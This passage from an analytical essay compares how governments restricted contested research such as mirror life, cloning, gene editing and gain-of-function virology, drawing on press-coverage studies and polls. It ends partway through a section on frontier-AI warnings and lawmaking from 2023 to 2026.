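Scientists concerned about mirror life set up a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to pay for further discussion. At a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. The US National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Several American funders said they would not support attempts to make mirror organisms, but Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026).

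The main opponent has been Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that the danger was too remote to justify limits on basic research. His group had needed nearly four years to synthesise one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium contains hundreds or thousands of different components. Nobody had yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from its parts. He proposed treating the first such assembly as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to regulate. More than a dozen investigators, including Zhu, were organising voluntary limits of their own.

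Zhu said that prohibiting dangerous mirror organisms should be uncontroversial. The disagreement is over the mirror ribosome, the machine that would assemble mirror proteins. Zhu wants one because it could speed up the search for drugs. Kate Adamala, who shared one of the 2019 grants, would stop short of building one because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Her position is safer if the warning is right, but it would also mean giving up much more, since many drug researchers would like a mirror ribosome and almost nobody needs a mirror bacterium.

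Others doubt that mirror life is dangerous. Some point out that certain sugars on the surface of microbes already occur in both mirror forms and that immune systems recognise both. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that among possible harms to humanity, mirror life was "about position 382 on my list". Researchers could use mirror molecules to test the immune response without building anything alive. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, wants such experiments done soon, although he is disappointed that scientific bodies have not already adopted a moratorium.

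### The funding exclusion of July 2026

The American policy that ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also covers mirror organisms, though ASPR mentions them only in a footnote. The policy bans only funding, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research.

The scientists' warning is the best explanation for the footnote. They had asked funders for such an exclusion and had met NIH officials before publishing. The warning does not explain the timing, because the policy grew out of the argument over COVID-19 and would have appeared without them. The exclusion is narrower than their request. It mentions organisms but not mirror genomes, full sets of mirror proteins or ribosomes, so most of what Zhu and the drug researchers want to do seems to remain eligible. A reviewer could still decide that a particular project had a substantial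 risk of producing a mirror organism.

Hardly anyone resisted the warning about mirror life, because little was at stake. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, the scientists behind the warning who had begun work on mirror cells had all looked forward to seeing the field succeed. They gave up that prospect but kept the rest of their research, and no company lost a product.

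Some policy researchers think the exclusion should be only a first step. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge American officials to start on legislation and treaties now because both take years. How hard the bills are to pass will probably depend on whether they cover mirror ribosomes. A ban on mirror bacteria alone would have almost no opponents, but one that also covered ribosomes would set Adamala's allies against scientists and companies that want to develop drugs.

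## Measurements of press coverage and public opinion

If alarm in the press led to bans, coverage should have increased before politicians acted, and heavier or more hostile coverage should have been associated with stricter rules. If public opinion led to bans, opinion should have changed before the bans. Researchers have tested the first idea with content analysis, in which they collect news stories, sort them by topic, tone or source using written criteria, and count them. Polls provide evidence on the second idea.

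Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002), in *Biotechnology and the American Media*, coded biotechnology stories in *The New York Times* and *Newsweek* from 1970 to 1999. Coverage grew through the 1980s and most of the 1990s, but came in bursts after major scientific announcements and was modest even in the peak years. The tone was overwhelmingly positive, and the stories focused mostly on scientific progress and economic prospects. Only the cloning debate of the late 1990s brought much more attention to ethics and controversy.

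Politicians also tried harder to ban cloning than other biotechnology of that period, which suggests a link between the tone of coverage and the political outcome, though either could have influenced the other. Ten Eyck (2005), in *The media and public opinion*, reports that Nisbet and Lewenstein found coverage both reflected and affected policy decisions. Reporters covering Clinton's directive or the bills in Congress were bound to write about controversy.

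### How recombinant DNA left the news

American news magazines barely covered the biologists' warning of 1974. Peterson (1996), in *Biotechnology in the Public Eye, 1973-1994*, looked for stories in *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* and found only one from that year, in *Time*. Daily newspapers probably gave the warning more space, but the political reaction in Cambridge and Congress did not come until 1976 and 1977.

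Rae Goodell, working from documents and press clippings in an MIT archive, divided the story into three phases. According to Peterson's summary, the controversy over safety lasted from about 1974 to 1977, declined until about 1979, and then gave way to interest in the new genetic engineering industry. Goodell attributed much of the decline to lobbying by scientists who feared that Congress would restrict basic research. Goodell (1986) also described a change in how the field dealt with reporters. As Hyde (2006) recounts in *News Coverage of Genetic Cloning*, geneticists resented the coverage of Asilomar and of Harvard's planned laboratory. Afterwards, journalists found less of the news themselves and got more from press officers and scientists whom the industry put forward.

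Peterson also describes a study by Nancy Pfund and Laura Hofstadter of newspapers, magazines and scientific periodicals from 1976 to early 1980. From late 1976 to mid-1977, reporters regularly quoted dissenting experts and lay people. By the end of 1977, when mainstream scientists were suggesting there was nothing left to debate, reporters seldom quoted critics directly. Pfund and Hofstadter suspected that reporters did not want to alienate their usual sources. Scientists also had reasons to keep quiet. In January 1978 an editorial in *Science* warned that a researcher who gave Congress a pretext for restrictive legislation could expect ill will from colleagues.

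The dates only partly support the inference from Goodell's account that scientists defeated the bills by managing the press. Kennedy's bill had stalled by October 1977, at about the time the critics were disappearing from the news, so their absence probably did not stall it. Their absence may have made it easier for the House to drop its own bill in 1978. Reporters also had a good reason to lose interest, because the evidence about K-12 had become reassuring.

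### Cloning after Dolly and Seed

Hyde collected all 230 stories mentioning genetic cloning that three American newspapers and three news websites published from 1996 to 1999. About 53% were mainly about techniques and 23% about social issues. Nearly three-quarters of the people quoted favoured cloning research and less than a fifth opposed it. Fewer than 2% of the stories focused on possible harms. Legislators were drafting bans, which we would not have expected from the tone of the coverage alone.

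However, Hyde measured attitudes to cloning research in general, including research on animals and cells. Two of the people journalists quoted most often, Dolly's creator Ian Wilmut and the industry lobbyist Carl Feldbaum, could appear in the press as supporters of cloning research even though they did not defend cloning a child, which most of the bans were meant to stop.

Studies of press coverage of human cloning found it much more negative. Hopkins (1998), in *Bad Copies*, identified three connected worries in the American media: that clones would lose their individuality, that anyone who wanted to clone a person must have pathological motives, and that scientists were out of control. Petersen, in *Biofantasies*, found that after Dolly the press presented therapeutic cloning as useful and legitimate and reproductive cloning as dangerous and illegitimate. Britain wrote much the same distinction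 into law, and Congress argued over it for years.

Seed's announcement is a useful test of timing because the European ban already existed. *Cloning sensations* (Horst, 2005) analysed the 54 articles that four Danish newspapers published about it in the three weeks from 7 January 1998. The writers disagreed about whether to educate the public, regulate the technique, resist it absolutely or treat the affair with irony, but all rejected cloning people. Many doubted that Seed could do it. Even so, his announcement received more immediate coverage than most other events in biotechnology over the next few years, including the completion of the human genome map in June 2000.

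The Danish coverage implied that the European ban was a more or less direct response to Seed, although ministers had adopted it two months earlier. A rise in coverage around the date of a signing is therefore poor evidence that coverage produced the law.

News coverage of Dolly is more likely to have affected policy, since it came before Clinton's directive and the European draft. But Priest (2001), in *Cloning*, judged that the uproar over the sheep was notable more for bringing ethics into the debate about biotechnology than for any lasting effect on opinion or policy. That judgment fits Congress, which never passed a ban, but it understates what happened in Europe.

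### Gene editing

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Science Media Monitor* provides the most useful dates for CRISPR. Its researchers coded the headlines of 857 English-language news items from July 2012 to July 2017 that mentioned both CRISPR and ethics. They rated 38% of the headlines positive, 19% negative and 43% balanced. They also counted the articles published in the two weeks after major events.

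| Event | Articles in the next 14 days |
|---|---|
| Doudna and Charpentier's CRISPR paper, August 2012 | 0 |
| Report that Chinese scientists had edited human embryos, April 2015 | 49 |
| Washington summit opens, 1 December 2015 | 93 |
| Congress blocks review of heritable editing, 18 December 2015 | 33 |
| Britain approves gene editing in human embryos, February 2016 | 62 |
| Report of human–pig embryos, January 2017 | 10 |

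The Annenberg Public Policy Center suggested that the December summit drew enough attention to help shape policymakers' views. Aderholt had introduced the American rider in June, so only the April coverage could have prompted it. Coverage of the summit could at most have helped the rider pass its final vote.

Neither the tone nor the amount of press coverage corresponded to the policy outcome. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones two to one while Congress was blocking clinical trials. Britain's decision to allow embryo research attracted almost twice as many articles as the vote in Congress.

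Congress kept renewing the rider while the subject got little attention. In *Playing God?*, Stapleton and Torres Yabar (2023) reviewed American online and television news and found that coverage of CRISPR was ambiguous and infrequent. They concluded that the media had not yet made the issue important enough to engage the public or policymakers. A restriction in an annual spending bill may not need much public interest to be renewed, because legislators can copy it from the previous year's bill.

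He Jiankui's announcement brought a much sharper burst of attention. Chinese media briefly presented his claim as a breakthrough before the condemnation began, according to the China Media Project. *Comparison of public discussions of gene editing on social media* tracks posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform, and on Twitter from late September 2018 to late January 2019. Most posts on each platform appeared in the ten days from 26 November to 5 December.

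China's criminal ban came two years later. This is some evidence against Downs's expectation that governments act while the public is alarmed or soon afterwards. But social media posts are a rough substitute for press coverage, and He's trial in December 2019 may have revived interest after the count ended.

### Quiet decisions about genetically modified crops

The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the amount of coverage could matter as much as its content. In Peterson's summary, people take any suggestion of risk seriously, so even balanced reporting of a dispute helps a technology's opponents.

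Plant biotechnology is a hard case for this theory. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, coded 767 articles published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. In 1986, the Reagan administration divided oversight among existing agencies and created no new regulation. The two newspapers together published 26 articles on the subject that year, and fewer than 20 a year through most of the 1990s, while regulators approved the first modified foods.

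Coverage peaked in 2000, after campaigners found StarLink, a modified corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled millions of boxes of food, but American rules changed only slightly and public concern remained low. By Mazur's reasoning, the heavier coverage should have helped opponents more than it did. Nisbet and Huge point out that the story competed with a disputed presidential election, and that plant biotechnology was a minor subject even at its peak.

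Their explanation is that where officials make a decision affects how the press covers it. Regulatory agencies mostly hear from scientists and companies, and science and business reporters write technical stories about their work. If the issue moves to Congress, political reporters take it up. There are more of them, they have more space, and they write about conflict. On this account, political action causes some of the increase in coverage, even if the coverage later encourages more political action.

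Nisbet and Huge scored each theme in an article 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it dominated. Political conflict averaged 0.47 in plant biotechnology stories from 2000 to 2002, while an earlier study using a similar scale found an average of 1.02 in stem-cell stories from 2001. Scientists who want to avoid legislation therefore have good reason to keep a dispute technical, as the organisers of Asilomar did. Critics can reasonably object that this also keeps the public out of decisions that affect it.

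### Gallup's cloning polls

In May 2001, 88% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that cloning humans was morally wrong. In May 2026, 86% did. Gallup's *Cloning* shows that the figure stayed between 81% and 90% in the intervening years. The share who found human cloning morally acceptable peaked at 16% in 2018 and was 9% in 2026.

Because opinion was so stable, it cannot explain when particular bills appeared or came to a vote. Clonaid announced its supposed cloned baby between the polls of May 2002 and May 2003, and 90% disapproved of human cloning in both. The announcement could hardly have turned many more people against cloning, but it could have made those who already disapproved pay more attention. The poll series began too late to show whether Dolly or Seed changed anyone's mind.

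For 25 years, at least four-fifths of the public has considered human cloning wrong, but this disapproval has not been enough to produce a federal ban. Most Americans have also disapproved of cloning animals throughout the series, by 64% to 27% in 2026, but the rival Senate bills concerned only human cloning.

The people most likely to influence policy may have been less troubled by animal cloning than others. Gallup's *America* (2001) reports that 56% of people with postgraduate education thought it should be allowed, against 19% of those with a high school education or less. Respondents disagreed much less about cloning humans, which only 9% of all respondents would have allowed.

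### How wording changes the answer

People who think something is immoral do not always want to outlaw it, so Gallup told respondents to answer the moral question regardless of their views on legality. Asking about morality rather than legality made almost no difference for human cloning, but offering an exception for research made a large difference. The questions below are paraphrased.

| Question about human cloning | Date | Answers |
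|---|---|---|
| Is it morally acceptable or morally wrong? | May 2001 | 7% acceptable, 88% wrong |
| Should it be allowed? | May 2001 | 9% yes, 89% no |
| Should cloning that leads to a human birth be legal? | 3–5 January 2003 | 11% legal, 86% illegal |
| Should it be banned, allowed for research, or not banned? | 13–16 January 2003 | 59% banned, 34% allowed for research, 4% not banned |

The last two polls were less than two weeks apart, and moral disapproval barely changed between 2001 and 2003. The drop from 86% to 59% is therefore more likely to reflect a difference in the questions than a change in opinion. One side in Congress could cite a public majority for outlawing the cloning of a child, and the other could cite one for a total ban.

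Gallup found an even wider range of support when it asked about different purposes. Only 8% favoured cloning designed to result in the birth of a human being, while 34% favoured cloning human embryos for medical research, 51% favoured cloning adults' cells for medical research, and 59% favoured cloning organs or body parts for transplants. A single figure for "cloning" would not show which of these activities the public wanted to stop.

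Polls about advanced AI can have the same problem. The same person could answer differently when asked about "banning" AI, "pausing" it or "slowing" it. Answers also depend on which systems the question covers. Someone might want to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and still want better medical software. The cloning results suggest that support for a total ban will look larger if a poll offers no exception for useful research.

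Comparing polls cannot establish how much a message's wording or speaker persuades people. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive different versions of the message. For example, they could test whether scientists' warnings about their own field are especially persuasive by attributing the same warning to an insider for some people and to an outside critic for others. The content analyses of recombinant DNA, cloning and gene editing did not do this. Susanna Hornig Priest came closer by asking small groups of adults and students to discuss biotechnology. They talked mostly about impacts and benefits, which may have reflected the emphasis in the newspapers, but Peterson describes the study's evidence of an effect as weak and indirect.

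### Salience and the vote of 2001

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people at a given time, can change while the share opposed stays the same. For example, Nisbet and Huge counted only 32 articles about animal or human cloning and 76 about stem-cell research in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in 2000. In 2001 the two papers published nearly 500 articles about stem cells, and the subject reached the top of the news agenda that summer. On 31 July the House passed Weldon's bill, its first vote for a total cloning ban.

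Disapproval of human cloning was 88% that May and 90% a year later, so increased attention to embryo research explains the vote's timing better than a change in public morals does. President Bush was deciding whether to fund stem-cell research, which gave political reporters a conflict to follow and opponents of embryo research a reason to act. The Senate faced the same public opinion and news but did not pass the bill.

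## Comparing the cases: which factors went with which outcome

Americans' disapproval of human cloning barely changed in 25 years, yet some states banned it and Congress did not, so public opinion alone cannot explain which activities governments ban. A few researchers have compared many cases to look for other explanations, though some of their case studies are very brief.

### Studies of many cases

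*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) is the most systematic comparison and covers twelve moratoria. To be included, a moratorium had to suspend a clearly defined activity, take effect formally or in practice, and be intended by at least some supporters as temporary or conditional. It also had to date from about 1950 or later, have caused significant American or international debate, and have an adequate literature. Seven of the twelve came from diplomacy, such as the halts to commercial whaling and nuclear testing. The other five concerned recombinant DNA, fetal research, human cloning, gain-of-function virology and genetically modified crops in the European Union.

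They sorted the cases by purpose:

- A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a hazard and write rules. Recombinant DNA and virology are the clearest examples.
- A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who think an activity is wrong whatever its consequences. Fetal research is the only pure example.
- A bargaining moratorium stops governments from taking tempting steps that would wreck a negotiation, such as strengthening their claims to Antarctica while they discuss how to govern it.

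Seven of the twelve each fitted only one type. Cloning was a mixture because people feared it would injure the child and also thought it wrong in itself.

The distinction is useful because research can answer only some objections. NIH relaxed its rules once biologists knew more about *E. coli* K-12. But when the whaling commission's scientists reported in 1990 that some stocks could support a hunt, the member governments kept the moratorium, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Herzog and Parson think many governments objected on principle and used scientific uncertainty as an argument.

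They also suggested that people inside a field would never support a moratorium based on principle. Cloning is a partial counterexample. In *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade body, backed Clinton's request for a pause on cloning people and wrote of a "moral and spiritual challenge". The industry gave up little by supporting the pause, because it wanted to clone genes and cells.

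The selection rule leaves out moratoria that were proposed but never adopted, including the 2015 proposal on human germline editing, so the study cannot show how often a call for a moratorium succeeds. It is also an unfinished law-school working paper, with some page references left blank.

Earlier comparisons used fewer cases. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, which Cook-Deegan wrote for Clinton's bioethics commission, covered fetal research, recombinant DNA and germline gene therapy. In a 2015 post for Stanford Law School that he called "very lightly researched", Greely found at least two cases in which scientists had called a halt to their own research until a meeting could sort out the issues. He counted cloning as only a partial example because he could not recall a formal call for a moratorium, but Herzog and Parson record that several scientific societies adopted voluntary five-year moratoria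 on it.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, looks at technologies that people had reasons to develop but held back. Its main example is American nuclear power, where increasing regulation made new plants uneconomical for decades while the rest of the economy kept growing. Another example is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The essay argues that restricted research often does not move abroad, because groups of innovative people are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Many of its cases get only one line, including the observation that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers. This is poor evidence of restraint, because nobody is known to have cloned any person.

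Harrison (2023) spent two to four hours on each protest movement examined in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, and disclosed having taken part in protests against AI. Harrison guessed that protest had raised the probability of cancellation by 30 to 60 percentage points for Harvard's balloon experiment and by 10 to 30 for SPICE, an earlier British project. Campaigners published their open letter hours after the SPICE team had postponed its test, and the project's lead scientist later blamed a possible conflict of interest over a patent. Harrison dates the Saami Council's letter about the Harvard flight to February 2022, eleven months after the project's advisers had recommended postponing the flight.

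Harrison guessed 30 to 50 points for Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops. This guess is better supported, since Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of those crops and surveyed six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France. The increase coincided with the arrival of the crops, but also with mad cow disease and the news about Dolly, which were unrelated to the crops. In 1999 twelve governments, enough to block any licence, announced that they would suspend approvals. Apart from the unveiling of Dolly, scientists' publicity about their own work seems to have contributed little.

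Technologies that nobody built are harder to count. Governments abandoned most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered, and nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller proposed. Such projects leave few traces, so restraint is probably more common than it looks. But governments also drop projects because of cost or infighting, and it is often impossible to tell whether fear of the consequences mattered.

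Lawyers who object to research bans can point to many badly drafted bills. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, legislators in at least 26 states introduced bills to ban cloning, which they defined in at least 14 ways. Bills in five states seemed to outlaw identical twins but not the technique that had produced Dolly. These critics are less convincing when they argue that scientists may respect their colleagues' codes as much as a law they can avoid by moving abroad, because He Jiankui ignored his colleagues' calls for restraint.

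### The seven cases side by side

The table covers the United States unless an entry names another place. "Beneficiaries" means organised groups that want what the research could produce.

| Case | Publicity | Speaker | Objection | Accident | Body able to set rules | Public money | Beneficiaries | Party alignment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Warning | Leaders of the field | Mainly safety | None | NIH | High | Universities, then drug companies | Weak | Guidelines, no federal statute |
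| Reproductive cloning | Unveiling (Dolly), then announcements | Respected, then fringe | Both | None in people | FDA, on doubtful authority | Low | Almost none | Opponents in both parties | Funding ban; criminal bans in some states and countries |
| Gain-of-function virology | Unveiling | Leaders of the field | Safety | At laboratories doing other work; pandemic of disputed origin | NIH and the health department | High | Virologists | Strong after 2020 | Pauses, then funding ban |
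| Heritable editing | Warnings, then unveiling | Leaders, then a defector | Both | No known injury | FDA | Low | Few before the start-ups of 2025 | Weak | Renewable moratorium; criminal ban in China |
| Ocean fertilisation | Announcement | Company | Mainly safety | None | London treaties | Low for the company | One company; oceanographers for research only | None apparent | Non-binding international limits |
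| Solar geoengineering | Unveiling | Two-man company | Both | None | Environment ministry (Mexico) | None for the company | Very few | Conservative activists in some states | Ban promised in Mexico; bans in some US states |
| Mirror life | Warning | Leaders of the field | Safety | None | Research funders | High | Drug researchers, for molecules and ribosomes | None apparent | Funding ban |

No single factor in the table separates the bans from the milder outcomes. Comparing pairs of cases that ended differently helps a little, because a factor both cases share cannot by itself explain the difference.

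### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function virology

In the disputes over both recombinant DNA and virology, safety was the main objection, leading scientists drew attention to the work, and researchers paused voluntarily. NIH paid for much of the research in both fields and could set conditions on it. Nobody showed that either kind of research had caused an outbreak. Despite these similarities, recombinant DNA ended up with guidelines and virology with a funding ban.

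Herzog and Parson, writing ten years before the ban, thought the virologists had used their pause badly. Berg's colleagues had worked out safety measures during theirs, but the flu researchers seemed to regard public fear as the main problem, and they resumed work before anyone had finished the risk assessment that NIH had called for. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson complained in *Nature* of "an academic exercise of self-justification". How the virologists used their pause, together with laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014, helps to explain why the government imposed its own pause that year.

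Insider control does less to explain the ban of 2026. Insiders also controlled Asilomar, where Berg chose the guests, so this factor cannot account for the whole difference. However, NIH's director insisted on public hearings before the agency finished its recombinant DNA guidelines, despite scientists' doubts.

The recombinant DNA and virology cases differed in several other ways. Most laboratories followed the recombinant DNA guidelines, while the 2017 review system for virology examined only a handful of projects. Experiments soon showed that K-12 was less dangerous than people had feared, but virologists had no equally reassuring result for a flu virus that spreads between mammals. Drug companies wanted recombinant bacteria, while the benefits of altered viruses were harder to demonstrate. The argument over virology also became partisan after a pandemic.

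All these differences favoured recombinant DNA, so comparing the two cases cannot show which mattered most. The review system was already weak before the pandemic, but the ban came only under the second Trump administration. This timing offers some evidence that the change of party was the immediate cause. The weak review system gave the field's opponents a strong argument.

### Cloning a child and cloning an embryo

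Reproductive and research cloning are a better pair to compare, because they begin with the same technique and Congress often dealt with both in the same bill. They also shared most of their publicity, so the attention given to Dolly, Seed and Clonaid cannot explain why Britain made reproductive cloning a crime but licensed research cloning, or why somewhat more countries prohibited reproductive than research cloning.

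Organised support remains a possible explanation for the different outcomes. Drug companies, universities and patient groups defended research cloning, while almost nobody defended cloning a child. The breadth of the moral objection is another possible explanation. Bush's bioethics council was united against cloning a child, but of the 17 members who stated a preference on research cloning, seven would have permitted it with regulation, three wanted a moratorium and seven wanted a ban. So a moral objection may not be enough for a ban if many people reject the objection and organised groups oppose the ban.

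Congress does not fit this pattern neatly. Members of both parties tried to restrict human cloning, as The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* recounts, but Congress banned neither activity, partly because many legislators would not deal with the two separately. A 2001 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *Stop, Think, but Don’t Ban Cloning*, accepted that a narrow ban would be impossible to enforce and proposed a five- or ten-year moratorium on both as a compromise that might appeal to all groups. Congress never adopted one. An unpopular activity may therefore escape a ban if the only bills that could ban it also cover a more popular one, a factor the table does not include.

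### Counterexamples to the usual explanations

A field can warn the public about itself and still face a ban, though the recombinant DNA story is often told as proof that warnings can prevent one. American officials excluded mirror life from federal funding after a warning, and the warnings of 2015 probably hastened the American rider on embryo editing. Perhaps scientists who warn get some of what they ask for. Berg's group asked for guidelines, and the scientists worried about mirror life asked funders not to fund it. However, governments did not adopt the global moratorium on heritable editing that Lander's group proposed in 2019.

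Moral objections also do not always lead to bans, or safety objections to regulation. Virology and mirror life lost federal funding over safety, while research cloning remained legal under federal law despite strong moral opposition. In all seven cases, governments restricted the technique before anyone had shown that the technique itself had injured people, so accidents are not necessary for restrictions.

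A field's dependence on public money explains what form a restriction takes better than it explains whether there is one. A president can cut off grants without a vote in Congress, as Clinton did less than two weeks after the news about Dolly. Privately funded work is harder to restrict because officials usually need a statute or an existing licensing power.

The presence of organised groups that stood to benefit from the research is the best of the simple explanations. It helps explain why recombinant DNA and research cloning survived, and why the mirror-life exclusion was narrow. But seed companies had much to gain from modified crops and still lost in Europe, where governments could block the crops by withholding a licence. The same companies did well in the United States, where modified varieties came to make up most of the planting of several major crops.

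Defenders of a technology therefore seem to do better when their opponents have to pass a law than when they themselves need a grant or a licence. Virologists needed grants, and companies that want to edit embryos need the FDA's permission. The biologists of the 1970s also needed grants, but NIH wanted to keep funding them, so needing permission is dangerous only when the people who give it are hostile or lose control of the decision. This pattern was drawn from these cases, so they cannot also be used to test it.

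### Why some pauses ended and others hardened

Most of the dates below for fetal research, crops and whaling come from Herzog and Parson.

| Pause | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An international meeting | Ended after seven months |
| Fetal research (US), 1974 | Advice from a national commission | Lifted in 1975, but blocked again from 1980 |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Reassessment after a scientific report in 1990 | Still in force in 2016 |
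| Modified crops (EU), 1999 | Stricter rules on risk, tracing and labelling | Approvals resumed in April 2004 |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | 60 days | Lasted a year |
| Gain-of-function funding (US), 2014 | A new review policy | Ended in 2017; a funding ban followed in 2026 |
| Trials of heritable editing (US), 2015 | The end of each budget year | Renewed for more than a decade |

Most of the pauses that ended were tied to a specific task, such as holding a meeting or writing a policy, and the people in charge wanted the work to resume. But setting a condition did not guarantee that a pause would end. The whaling commission received its scientific report on time but kept the moratorium, because resuming the hunt required a three-quarters vote for new catch limits.

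Fetal research shows how a pause can become a ban through neglect. Regulations from 1975 allowed some research on embryos and fetuses after review by an ethics board, but the board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Without the board, researchers could not get federal money. Congress turned this accidental halt into a legal prohibition in 1985. Clinton persuaded Congress to lift it in 1993, but after Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, the Dickey Amendment restored a ban on funding for embryo research. This lends some support to the view that restrictions on partisan subjects change with elections.

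An expiry date helps end a ban only if renewal is difficult. Under a draft of Clinton's cloning bill in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, the ban would have lapsed after five years, with a report from the bioethics commission due six months earlier. Supporters would then have had to win a new vote to keep the ban. Supporters of the rider on embryo editing don't need to win a separate vote, because the rider is part of a spending bill that Congress has to pass.

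Permanent statutes can last long after their original justification has weakened. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 law, forbade food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose. Scientists soon learned that much ordinary food contains traces of such substances, but Congress did not revise the law until 1996. Executive policies are easier to change. The 2024 virology policy, for example, was in place only briefly.

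Herzog and Parson expected more conflict over cloning as research progressed, because better techniques would weaken the safety objection and provoke people who objected on principle. But ten years later Congress still had not passed a ban and American opinion had hardly moved, so the stalemate has been more durable than they expected.

### What a funding limit did to stem-cell research

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), a peer-reviewed paper, provides the best measurement of how a partial restriction affects research. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed but not on new ones. This policy gave the field its first federal money, as Furman and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper. An article by ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank, therefore overstates the restriction by calling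 it a ban on federal funding.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in research that a policy affected with the change in similar research that it did not affect. They measured both through citations to important scientific articles. Suppose that American work in the comparison group doubled after 2001. The method would then expect American stem-cell work to double as well, say from 50 papers to 100. If it reached only 62, the shortfall would be 38%. (These numbers are invented.)

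The actual shortfall was 35% to 40%. The recovery after 2003 came mainly from researchers at elite American institutions and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. Both groups could probably find other money or laboratories more easily than most. Under federal restrictions, Fred Gage's group at the Salk Institute could study human embryonic cells only with private money, which required raising funds and setting up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Gage said he was limiting his effort in the field, The Scientist reported in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

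The limit therefore slowed American research for a time but didn't stop it, and it changed who did the work. It also seems to have encouraged independent research in countries without such limits, which counts against AI Impacts' argument that restricted research tends not to move elsewhere.

The estimate is fairly credible because nobody had predicted the form of the policy, so scientists could not have adjusted to it in advance. But it depends on the assumption that stem-cell research would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the comparison group, which is hard to check for a field that was only three years old. Citations are also a poor measure of how many treatments patients gained or lost. A criminal ban would probably have a larger effect, because private money could not replace the missing grants.

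### Seven cases and eight factors

The table has eight factors. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 256 combinations, and seven cases can cover less than 3% of them.

With so few cases, a meaningless factor can easily seem important. Suppose we sorted the seven outcomes into "ban" and "no ban", then tossed a coin for each case to decide whether a factor was present. The chance that the factor would match the outcomes in all seven cases, or be their exact opposite, is 2 in 128. With eight such factors, the chance that at least one would fit this well is about 12%. If we excused one mismatch per factor as a special circumstance, the chance would rise to about 66%.

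Classifying the factors leaves a lot of room for judgment, even though they are not random. For example, virology became a partisan subject between 2014 and 2025, and cloning counts as banned in Britain but legal under American federal law.

The cases also overlap, so fewer than seven are independent. One American policy produced the 2026 outcomes for both virology and mirror life. The biodiversity treaty's decision on solar geoengineering grew out of its decision on ocean fertilisation, and one Chinese law covers both edited and cloned embryos. Several factors also vary together. Virology, for example, is the only case with a pandemic and also the one in which the national parties divided most clearly, so the table cannot separate the two effects.

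## Frontier AI, 2023 to 2026: what developers said and what lawmakers did

By December 2026, the people who build frontier AI had been warning the public about it for nearly four years. No government had banned its development, and the proposed bans were still bills. The measures that had become law mostly required companies to publish, test and report. The table lists publicity from inside the field alongside what officials and voters did.

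| Date | Publicity from inside the field | Official action and its status |
|---|---|---|
| March–June 2023 | Pause letter; Altman's Senate testimony; extinction statement | European Parliament backs duties for general-purpose models (draft law) |
| October 2023 | | Biden's executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025) |
| August–September 2024 | | EU AI Act (law); California's SB 1047 (vetoed) |
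| September–October 2025 | Statement against superintelligence | California's SB 53 (law) |
| January–March 2026 | Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI | Data-centre moratorium in the US Senate (bill) |
| July–September 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face; Amodei's first essay on slowing down | EU delays some duties (law); American and British bans on superintelligence (bills); White House accord (voluntary) |
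| November 2026 | Estimate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research; Amodei's second essay | Local votes against data centres; California sues OpenAI |

### Warnings and forecasts before the break-in

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed, but no leading company paused and no government imposed a moratorium.

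That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a milder request, telling a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed it. The statement proposed no particular law for legislators to enact, which made it easy to sign.

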